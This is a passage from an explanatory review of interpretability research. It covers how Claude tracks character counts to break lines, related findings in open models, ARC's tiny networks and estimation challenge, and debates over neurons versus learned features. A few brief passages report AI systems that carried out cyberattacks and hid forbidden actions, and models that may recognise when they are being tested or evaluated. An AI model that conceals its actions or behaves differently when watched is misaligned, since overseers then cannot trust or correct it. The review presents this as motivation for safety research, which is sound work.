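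GPT-2 provided an early example of such a curve. The model adds a learned vector to each token's embedding, with a different vector for each of 1,024 positions. In 2023 Adam Yedidia plotted these vectors and found that they form a helix (*GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*). The similarities between them also show ringing. One reader of Yedidia's post suggested that something might be keeping the vectors at a constant length, which would make a helix a natural shape. Gibson (2025) found that their length varies only moderately after the first 100 positions, and that this could limit the side effects of GPT-2's rescaling steps. This makes the suggestion more plausible but doesn't prove it.

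### Testing the count

To find out whether Claude uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain it from an early layer. Claude's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. These dimensions therefore seem to be used mainly for predicting newlines.

The team then changed the count at the end of the aluminum passage by subtracting the average activation for a count of 42 and adding the average for another count. They made a matching change at the previous word, "also", so that the two counts still differed by six. These substitutions changed whether Claude predicted a newline, even when the team replaced only the six dimensions of the curve.

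### Comparing the count with the line width

The line widths stored at the newlines form a curve of their own. In the residual stream, the vector for a count of 50 is more similar to the vector for a width of 50 than to other widths, but the cosine similarity is only about 0.25. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

Attention heads called boundary heads compare the current character count with the line width. In the first one the team examined, one set of weights turns the count into a query and another turns the width into a key. Together, these weights bring the two curves together and rotate one along the other. The highest similarity between the curves rises to about 1 and shifts to where the count is slightly smaller than the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

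The rotation does the work of a subtraction. Suppose both curves were simple circles on which each character takes up 2 degrees. A count *i* is then at an angle of 2*i* degrees and a width *k* at 2*k* degrees. If the head rotates the count forward by five characters, the similarity is

$$\cos\big(2^\circ\,(i+5-k)\big).$$

The similarity depends only on *k* − *i*, the number of characters left, and is highest when five are left. With eight left, the angle is 6 degrees and the similarity is 0.99, whether the count is 42 and the width 50 or the count is 72 and the width 80. One head can therefore detect the end of a line of any width.

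If the count were stored as a single number, the head could only multiply it by the width. A count of 45 in a line of 50 would give 2,250, while a count of 50 in a line of 100, which is only half full, would give 5,000. No threshold on the product separates nearly full lines from the rest.

The faster waves in Claude's curve sharpen this peak, much as faster waves help separate neighbouring orientations in InceptionV1. The rotation works only if the head's weights can slide the curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues prove that this is possible for a loop built from waves, though it isn't for most strongly curved loops.

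One boundary head isn't enough to measure how many characters are left in the line, because its response rises to a peak and then falls. The first head the team studied, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. A head that peaks elsewhere can distinguish the two cases, and Claude has several boundary heads, each with a different offset. They usually come in sets of about three, and more than one layer has such a set.

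The three heads that the team plotted divide the work as follows:

| Head | Characters left where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

Each head's output lies nearly along a straight line, but the sum of the heads' outputs is a curve in two dimensions, on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Removing those two dimensions again mainly made Claude worse at predicting newlines. Substituting a different number of remaining characters also changed Claude's prediction in the aluminum passage.

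Gurnee and colleagues compare the features that these heads activate to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall. Both come in families whose members respond to different distances.

### Deciding whether the word fits

The boundary heads respond to the end of the line whatever the next word is. Features much later in the network determine whether the line breaks. In the attribution graph for the aluminum passage, the most influential feature is active when the next word would make the line too long. It raises the score of the newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and one for being near the end of the line.

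About nine tenths of the way through the network, Claude represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next token along nearly perpendicular directions. Each combination of the two can be plotted as a point, with characters left on one axis and token length on the other. Claude should break the line when the point falls on the side of the diagonal where the token is longer than the space left, and a weighted sum is enough to tell which side that is. If both quantities were added together along one direction, 8 characters left with a 9-character token would look the same as 9 characters left with an 8-character token, even though only the first requires a line break.

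Gurnee and colleagues found the dividing plane from averages in three dimensions, then tested it on individual tokens in real text. Its AUC was 0.91, so given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors come from the plane, and others from cases where Claude predicted a different word from the one that followed.

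The plane is the least tested part of the account because the team didn't intervene on it as they did on the two curves. It also doesn't cover words made of several tokens, where the next token's length isn't the word's length.

Claude apparently relies mostly on the length of the most likely next word to decide whether to break a line. It could in principle add up the probabilities of all the words that are too long to fit and give the total to the newline, but it doesn't seem to. The researchers compared its predictions at the end of a line with those for the same text without newlines, and the two differed in ways that such a transfer wouldn't explain.

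Other features respond to the opposite case, when a word only just fits. They lower the scores of the newline and of long tokens. Lowering the scores of long tokens makes sense because any other word in that place would also have to be short. Another family of features tracks how much space the previous line left unused. If that line stopped ten characters before the limit, the next word must be long, or it would have fitted there.

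### An optical illusion for a language model

The team then used their account to predict how to mislead Claude. They looked at what else the counting heads do in ordinary text and found that some, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, attend to "@@" instead in git diffs, files that list the changes between two versions of a program. The "@@" marks the end of a header, so it makes sense to start counting after it.

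When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the line's length, the heads attended to the "@@" as well as to the newline, and Claude no longer reliably predicted a line break.

To test whether any odd characters would have this effect, the team also tried 180 different pairs in the same place. Most lowered the newline's probability somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few severely disrupted the prediction, and nearly all of those looked like code or punctuation used to separate things, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention also tended to lower the newline's probability more.

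This correlation supports the account, although code symbols could also affect Claude in other ways, such as by making a different kind of text seem likely. Such effects less easily explain the results of a further test, in which the researchers asked Claude which of two lines was shorter. Inserting "@@" changed its answer, regardless of the order of the choices. When the text after the "@@" was longer than the other line, Claude said the other line was shorter, as expected if it counts from the "@@".

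A text usually has many earlier lines of slightly different lengths, and the team doesn't know how Claude combines these lengths into one width. It might take the longest line or give more weight to recent ones. The team also didn't study how Claude handles uncertainty about its count, documents whose width changes, or several plausible next words of different lengths.

### The same curve in other models

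Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. In February 2026, Sinii and Balagansky looked for the curve in open models instead (*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*). They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction contained a newline where a line should end.

| Model | Correct newlines | Best probe (*R*²) | Layer of best probe |
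|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 family | 12% to 20% | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

The probe results for GPT-2 come from one model in the family. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 model has far more parameters than Pythia-410M but got only 19.7% right. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data does. GPT-2 represents token positions on a helix, but tokens vary in length, so their positions don't give the number of characters in a line.

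In most of the other models, the average activations formed a smooth, helix-like curve, and sparse features peaked at positions all along the line. But three principal components usually captured about 95% or more of the variation, while Claude needed six. The count was also never easiest to read in the first two layers, where Claude's heads already estimate it well. These models may have a simpler curve and build it later. Sinii and Balagansky also used text with a single line width, while Gurnee and colleagues used many widths.

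They also report that the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters, and note that this matches the width of the lines. The match could come from the method, because the principal components of a smooth curve tend to be waves that fit the range of the data, and here the data stopped at 150 characters.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B in November 2026. When they extended the range to 300 characters, the helix did not turn a second time in the three dimensions they had chosen. Their other measurements agree well with Sinii and Balagansky's. A probe worked best at layer 5, and three components captured 96.8% of the variation in the averages.

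They also ran the test that Sinii and Balagansky's study lacked. Removing those three components raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a line width of 150, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. So Llama uses this part of its activations to break lines.

Todd and colleagues then tried to improve Llama by correcting its curve. They added a small set of trainable weights to the early layers and trained them only to move the activations towards a perfect helix, without using the correct newline positions. Averaged over widths up to 300, Llama's error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on newlines.

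It is tempting to conclude that the helix is what matters, but the rest of their results don't fit that so well:

- Copying only the corrected helix into the original model reduced the error from 13.5 to just 12.9. Copying the layer's whole activation gave the full improvement.
- Training the activations to match the plain count along a single direction worked nearly as well as the helix, with an error of 7.9.
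- Training towards a helix in three random directions still reduced the error to 10.6.
- Removing the three directions that their probes had found, rather than the principal components, had little effect at widths up to 150.

The training evidently improved something outside the directions it targeted, so a perfect helix is a useful training target for Llama but an incomplete description of how Llama stores the count.

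### Counting down

Breaking lines is one of many tasks that involve a target length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences that had a given number of words and ended in a given word. They found three heads in one layer that attend to the requested length. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end, much like boundary heads with different offsets.

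The model also uses these heads when it has to infer the length. The team showed it two random strings of equal length and then a third. When they replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end close to the shorter length. In this task, the queries for the current position and the keys for the target length lie on two curves. For two of the three heads, the queries and keys are most similar where position and length are about equal, and the similarities show ringing.

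To find other uses, the researchers searched a large collection of text for places where the heads' output resembled their output near the end of a sentence. The results included the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, table cells and hashes (fixed-length strings that identify a file). The researchers selected these examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so the examples show where the heads are active but not that the model relies on them there. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Claude study, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but it is good evidence that the mechanism isn't specific to Claude or to line breaks.

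In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari studied a small transformer trained only to break lines. Such a curve appeared during a fairly abrupt transition, at the same time as accurate line breaks. Removing the curve's dimensions had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve took shape.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

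Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested whether the findings extend to four other kinds of ordered quantity: how deeply brackets are nested, how far a line of Python is indented, the row and column in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number. They used two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B.

A single principal component captured over 90% of the variation between the averages for bracket depth and table columns. Indentation needed two or three components, table rows one to four, and magnitudes four or five. The magnitudes showed no clear order, although probes could read them to some extent.

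Bassi and Tomar treat their results for brackets and columns as a replication of Claude's curve, but the match is doubtful. If one component accounts for over 90% of the variation, their averages lie almost on a straight line, whereas Claude's character counts require six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues also found ringing and a curve shaped like the seam of a baseball in how Claude represents rows and columns.

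The bracket result could also be explained by a feature for "not inside any brackets" alone, because in the smaller Gemma model the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 clearly stood apart. The probes for bracket depth were only 53% to 57% accurate on new examples, compared with 99% or more on their training examples. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the models can read the depth from the bracket token itself, but the same bracket can occur at any depth.

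Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head rearranges the distances between the averages when it forms its queries. On a scale where 0 means no rearrangement, the strongest head for indentation scored 0.80 in Qwen3 and at most 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen3's strongest heads for indentation kept the levels in order, as a boundary head does with character counts. Its heads for magnitudes rearranged the averages nearly as much but scrambled their order. So the indentation heads are the best candidates for a mechanism like Claude's, but Bassi and Tomar tested only whether each quantity could still be read with probes after an intervention. Nobody has yet shown that Qwen3 uses those heads to indent code.

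## Tiny networks that find the second-largest number

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, is far too large for anyone to read weight by weight. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that ARC's researchers more or less understand a network with 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into another with 432, about as many as Primozic's binary adder, but did not fully understand it.

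The collection contains networks for four simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on one of them, finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Given 3, 9, 4, 7, the correct answer is the fourth position, because only 9 is larger than 7. A programmer would write code that stores the two largest numbers so far and their positions, and updates them as each new number arrives.

These networks are recurrent. Their state *h* has one value per neuron and starts at zero. When a number *x* arrives, the state becomes

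$$h_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}\,h+W_{hi}\,x).$$

After the network reads the last number, a third set of weights turns its state into a score for each position. The network has no counter for its current position, so it must track this through changes in its state. ARC studied three of these networks closely, using random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero.

| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy |
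|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% |

### Two numbers

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. *AlgZoo* first rescales the neurons so that one has an input weight of 1 and the other −1, without changing what the network computes. After rescaling, each neuron multiplies its own previous value by a number between −1 and 0, and the other neuron's previous value by 1 or more.

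Suppose these recurrent weights are −0.5 and 1.5, and the list is 4, 5. After the 4, the neurons hold 4 and 0. After the 5, the first holds 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the second holds 1.5 × 4 − 5 = 1. The output weights favour the first position when the first neuron's value is larger, so the network correctly chooses the 4.

The neurons' on and off states divide the plane of possible inputs into six regions. With *a* as the first number and *b* as the second, the example network does the following.

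| First number | Second number | Neurons on | Second neuron minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | below 0.5*a* | second | 1.5*a* − *b* |
| positive | between 0.5*a* and 1.5*a* | both | 2*a* − 2*b* |
| positive | above 1.5*a* | first | 0.5*a* − *b* |
| negative | below 1.5*a* | second | 0.5*a* − *b* |
| negative | between 1.5*a* and 0.5*a* | both | 2*a* − 2*b* |
| negative | above 0.5*a* | first | 1.5*a* − *b* |

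A positive result means *b* is smaller. When only one neuron is on, *a* and *b* are far enough apart that the sign is correct even though the formula weights them unequally. The cases where *a* and *b* are nearly equal all fall in the two regions where both neurons are on. There the network is always right only if it gives *a* and *b* exactly equal weight.

In the trained network, those two weights agree to within about one part in 2,048. If we plot each pair of numbers as a point, this mismatch tilts the network's dividing line away from the correct one by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions. The inputs are equally common in every direction, so the network should be wrong for 1/(2π × 2,048) of them, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

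The researchers also built a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. In this version, the two regions for close calls shrink to nothing.

### Predicting accuracy from the weights

Calculating that error rate is an example of what ARC means by an explanation. Hilton calls the result a mechanistic estimate because it deduces the network's accuracy from its structure. The alternative is sampling, or running the network on random lists and counting the mistakes. A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. For a network choosing among ten positions, an accuracy of 10% is a mechanistic estimate that requires no analysis.

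One of the two ways ARC judges an estimate is to compare its squared error with that of sampling that uses the same amount of computation. For the two-number network, a handful of operations gave an estimate that sampling would have needed tens of thousands of samples to match. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as random sampling if it is given suitable hints about the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

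The other way is surprise accounting, which is stricter. It counts, in bits, how many coincidences the explanation has to take as given. A check that could equally well have gone either way costs one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to within one part in 2,048 costs 11. The bill for the two-number network was:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
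- 4 bits for checking which input counts for more in each of the four regions with one neuron on.
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions.

Full understanding requires the total not to exceed the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Hilton thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this condition, since training probably had to tune the weights for close calls, but nobody has measured the bits of optimisation. The middle item also looks unnecessary, because in those four regions the answer follows from whether a recurrent weight is larger than 1, which the researchers had already checked.

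### Three numbers

The next network has four neurons and reads three numbers. The sign of the first number gives two cases, the second number splits each case into at most five, and the third splits each of those ten into at most 14. There could be up to 140 regions instead of six. The researchers did not think that checking each region separately would be an adequate explanation.

Approximate symmetries reduced the work. The example with two numbers has an exact symmetry because changing the signs of both inputs only reverses the sign of the result, so checking three of the six regions is enough. In a trained network, symmetries hold only roughly, so relying on them saves computation but introduces some error.

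The researchers estimated the network's accuracy in two ways, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they understand this network more or less fully, although they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

### Ten numbers

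With 16 neurons and ten numbers, going through the regions is hopeless, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers looked for features instead, and found five neurons that they could describe. After rescaling, and ignoring small weights, these neurons update as follows, where *n*₂ is the previous value of neuron 2 and so on:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{neuron 2} &= \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4)\\
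\text{neuron 4} &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x-n_2-n_4)\\
\text{neuron 7} &= \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4-x)\\
\text{neuron 6} &= \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2-x)\\
\text{neuron 1} &= \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4+n_6-n_7-x)
\end{aligned}$$

On the list 3, 9, 4, 7 they take these values.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
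| 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the maximum.

Neurons 6 and 1 measure the same shortfall, but neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. In the last row, leaving out the 4 doesn't change the shortfall, because the maximum is still 9. Leaving out the 9 reduces the shortfall to zero, because 7 is then the largest. Together, the three neurons show where the maximum was and that the latest number is the second largest.

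One way to find the second-largest of ten numbers is to compute the maximum ten times, leaving out a different number each time, though a programmer would be unlikely to choose this method. A hand-built network with 22 neurons computed all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and reached 99% accuracy.

The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be a copy of the handmade one. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in the handmade version. They also ignored the small weights, which causes larger errors for more complicated neurons. They therefore have no good estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights.

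### Progress by readers of the post

ARC invited other researchers to produce such an estimate, and some readers started work in the comments. One reader of *AlgZoo* examined neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. Their input from the previous state is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The formula fits with an *R*² of 0.992, though only about 0.95 for some subsets. The reader had only partly worked out how the network's weights produce this pattern.

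Keane, another commenter, set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced the network's accuracy, so few if any of the 11 unexplained neurons are redundant.

Keane also proposes that the network tracks time through the angle of its state, which moves along a spiral with each step. The output weights convert this angle into a position in the list. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, distinguishes lists where the largest number comes first from lists where the second-largest does. If this is right, the angle tracks time somewhat like a clock hand, although nothing in the network's design or task is periodic.

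Another participant asked Keane to estimate the accuracy from this description, which would mean deriving the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied that this was getting close. Neither reader has yet published a description that predicts the 95.3% accuracy.

### A stricter test than ablation

Keane's ablations require much less understanding of the network than ARC's standard does. A researcher can remove neuron 7, run the network on a few thousand lists and count the extra mistakes without knowing what the other 15 neurons do, because those neurons still carry out their part of the calculation. An estimate from the weights has to follow the numbers through all 16 neurons and ten steps, and account for the network's mistakes as well as its successes.

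Sampling is also hard to match when the network is this small. Running the network on one list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand random lists take about 2.9 million and typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. With the same amount of computation, a mechanistic method would have to be at least as accurate on average over many similar networks, since an estimate for a single network could be right by luck. Hilton would consider such a method a major research breakthrough. The proofs for networks that combine permutations also had to take less computation than checking every input, but they had to guarantee a minimum accuracy, while ARC's estimates need no guarantee.

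The account of the five neurons clearly fails ARC's standard, which measures whether an explanation is complete, but it is still useful. It was enough to design a network that outperforms the trained one, and it suggests where to look for the trained network's mistakes. The running maximum starts at zero, so these neurons hardly respond to earlier numbers that are negative. Unless other neurons compensate, the trained network should do poorly on lists with fewer than two positive numbers, which make up about 1% of random lists. A researcher who wants to find a particular weakness like this may not need a complete explanation.

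### Beating sampling on random networks

Conversely, a method can beat random sampling without explaining anything. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes an example, a contest for algorithms that use a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs. The networks are plain MLPs with random weights. Even tiny trained networks are too difficult for now, so ARC hopes to solve the random case first and then adapt the methods to each step of training. Its existing methods beat sampling on wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows.

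According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed on 17 October 2026. No final ranking seems to have appeared by early December, but some contestants have described their entries.

*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a first-phase entry that scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. Part of that was a bonus for unused computing budget, and the squared error itself was 2.7 times lower. The method runs every network on the same fixed set of evenly spread inputs, so it gives better estimates than random sampling without analyzing the weights. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), from the second phase, calculates three quarters of its estimate from the weights and takes one quarter from sampling.

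ARC rules out the first kind of method by requiring estimates to be mechanistic, but it has defined that word only informally. Its researchers had hoped to replace it with a formal condition. The squared error of random sampling is proportional to 1/*n* after *n* samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The researchers conjectured that for any calculation with random inputs, some mechanistic method improves just fast enough to keep the sum of its own squared errors finite. AI systems could then have searched for explanations by looking for methods with this property.

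The conjecture is very likely false. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related version. They checked the counterexample in the proof language Lean. Evenly spread inputs often have the property too, so the property wouldn't have singled out explanations even if the conjecture were true. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues are only slightly less confident in it. They regret spending about a person-year on a formal problem that AI systems were likely to solve soon.

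Moving from random networks to trained ones may be the harder part. *The Weights Already Know* (Henry, 2026), a draft study by a contestant, applied formulas of the kind used in the contest to 1,569 trained networks. The formulas' error stayed at a few percent through 32 layers on random networks, but exceeded 80% by the middle layers on trained ones. The formulas assume that the weights are unrelated, but training creates relations between them. A correction fitted to the trained networks reduced the error by a factor of 7 to 12 in the middle layers, but failed on half-trained networks.

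### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

This work on toy problems has a practical aim. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan to watch a powerful AI system's training for new structure, use that structure to estimate from the weights how often the system would fail catastrophically, and then train the system to lower that estimate. Sampling can't estimate this rate if the failure is so rare that it never occurs in a test, or if the system can recognise tests.

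ARC's executive director argues for this ambitious approach in *Returning to ARC*. Developers don't know why their models work, so they can't tell which new situations would make them fail. Current safety methods depend on models generalising well from training, or on people recognising harmful behaviour. The director estimates a 20 to 30% chance that these methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Developers would then have little time to invent replacements, so it makes sense to start now.

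The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally find in their work. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. If so, the kind of automatic search that trains a network could also explain it. The director thinks the first assumption is very likely to be true and the second is less likely than not, and puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals at about 10%.

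The pragmatic side starts from problems that exist today. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and measures progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team member Neel Nanda, who had worked out how the modular addition network works, cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model could tell it was being evaluated. Researchers can study that question without knowing what most of the model's neurons do.

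Anthropic's interpretability team, which traced how Claude adds numbers and breaks lines, made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, but now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. AI systems have also carried out real cyberattacks and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside them at the time. A complete account of a model has proved difficult to obtain. Methods that translate internal activity into text are already useful for monitoring, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

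AlgZoo supports the pragmatic side's argument about how much work full explanations take. If experts can't fully explain 432 parameters, they won't explain a frontier model neuron by neuron in time to help with this year's incidents. AlgZoo is weaker evidence against ARC's plan, which relies on automatic methods and treats analysis by hand as a warm-up. But those methods also haven't yet matched sampling on the 432-parameter network, and Henry's results suggest that going from random to trained weights is a large step.

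The two sides disagree more about what is achievable than about what would be valuable. *Returning to ARC* praises much of the current work on safety and presents ARC's approach as a backup in case that work fails. It also says that if the approach doesn't work, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

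## Neurons, learned features or curves as the unit of explanation

The explanations so far use different units. InceptionV1's curve detectors are individual neurons, the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 consists of features from a sparse dictionary, and Claude's character count is a position on a curve. For several years, most researchers thought neurons in large models each responded to too many unrelated things to be studied directly. Since October 2026, a group at the AI company Goodfire has argued that this view was mistaken.

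### Why neurons seemed unusable

The pessimism about neurons came largely from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more properties than it has neurons. Suppose a network has to represent three properties with only two activations. It can assign them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first property is present, the activations are 1 and 0. Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, leaving only the first property.

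When the first two properties occur together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. But if each property occurs independently in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 3 inputs in 10,000. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* makes the general point that a network can store more features than it has dimensions without losing performance, provided the features are rarely active.

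The first activation in this example responds to all three properties, so no single name fits it. Rotating all three directions by the same angle would work equally well, so the mix of properties in each activation is arbitrary. If large networks are like this, studying single neurons won't work, and researchers first have to recover the directions that represent the properties. Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to do that.

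### What a dictionary leaves out

A dictionary only approximates the activations it describes. To measure the error, researchers replace the real activations with the dictionary's version and run the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at one layer, with the best dictionaries of the time, usually made a language model predict text about as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Studying a circuit requires dictionaries at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

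Most papers reported the error in a way that made it look small. If a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 10.0 when a layer's activations are all set to zero, and rises to only 2.4 with the dictionary in place, the dictionary is said to have "recovered" 95% of the loss. But almost anything does well compared with zeroing a whole layer, and a language model with a loss of 2.4 may be much weaker than one with a loss of 2.0. In replies to Bushnaq, Leo Gao and Neel Nanda agreed that this measure is misleadingly high, though Nanda warned that it is hard to convert a loss into an equivalent amount of computing power.

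Dictionaries also fall behind even simple baselines on AxBench, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on the blog of Stanford researcher Chris Potts. AxBench tests methods for detecting concepts in language models and using those concepts to steer the models.

### Features first, then curves

Even a perfectly accurate feature dictionary can give a needlessly complicated explanation. Gurnee and colleagues used ten features to describe Claude's character count, although the count is a single quantity. They call this fragmentation a "complexity tax". The explanation becomes more complicated when quantities interact. If ten features describe the count and another ten describe the line width, a researcher has up to 100 pairs of features to consider. A geometric description covers all the pairs with one operation, in which an attention head rotates one curve along another.

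The feature and curve descriptions of the activations are largely consistent. The ringing in the curve appears as interference between overlapping features in the feature description. Gurnee and colleagues found the same family of features in dictionaries of different sizes, except that some features split according to line width.

But the researchers would probably not have found the curve without the features. They had made little progress by probing alone, and they suspected a curve only after the dictionary found large families of related features. To plot it, they also had to know the character count of every token. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is difficult for concepts nobody knows how to measure. A curve is often a better final description than a list of features, but there is still no general method for finding one from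 scratch.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire describe the company's similar shift from sparse autoencoders to geometric structure. Later in 2026, McGrath also co-wrote a study in favour of neurons as the unit of explanation.

### The circuit that started it

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that the best-known evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was wrong. Cammarata, who calls the essay a working hypothesis, was first author of the 2020 study of curve detectors and had helped establish the case against neurons as the unit of explanation.

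That evidence included a circuit Cammarata found with Chris Olah in 2019. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread into a set of neurons in the next layer that otherwise responded to dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does, so the circuit shows only that some dog neurons also respond to cars, which ordinary generalisation could explain. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

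The other famous example was a neuron that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports the researcher's new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape shared by both. This explanation is weaker than the argument about the missing reader, because almost any two objects share some shape. The evidence would be convincing if the neuron responded strongly to plain V shapes with no cat or car in the picture, similar to the artificial curves that the 2020 team used.

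Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements from later network designs, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but after retraining, he found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the neurons had been mixed because the network had too few of them, the retrained network should have had the same problem. Cammarata attributes the earlier result to the old design, which he says made the later layers overflow, and to the weak tools of the time.

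He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, whereas superposition predicts that each would represent more unrelated things. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds.

These comparisons test superposition more directly than any single circuit could. But they depend on someone judging what is "easy to interpret", and here that person also proposed the theory. They also concern image classifiers, which have to store far less information than a language model does.

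For neurons that still look mixed, Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches out from one concept to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". In the finished neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated without the intermediate step that connects them. He also retrained the original InceptionV1 design, tracked the least legible neurons he could find, and saw them grow into neighbouring concepts in the same way.

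### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's claims about language models rest on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audit rates neuron "poles" instead of whole neurons. In models of this kind, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums of the residual stream *h*, one of which first passes through a smooth relative of the ReLU:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

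The activation is about 5.7 if the two sums are 3 and 2, and about −5.7 if they are 3 and −2. The neuron can thus respond strongly in either the positive or the negative direction, and each direction is called a pole.

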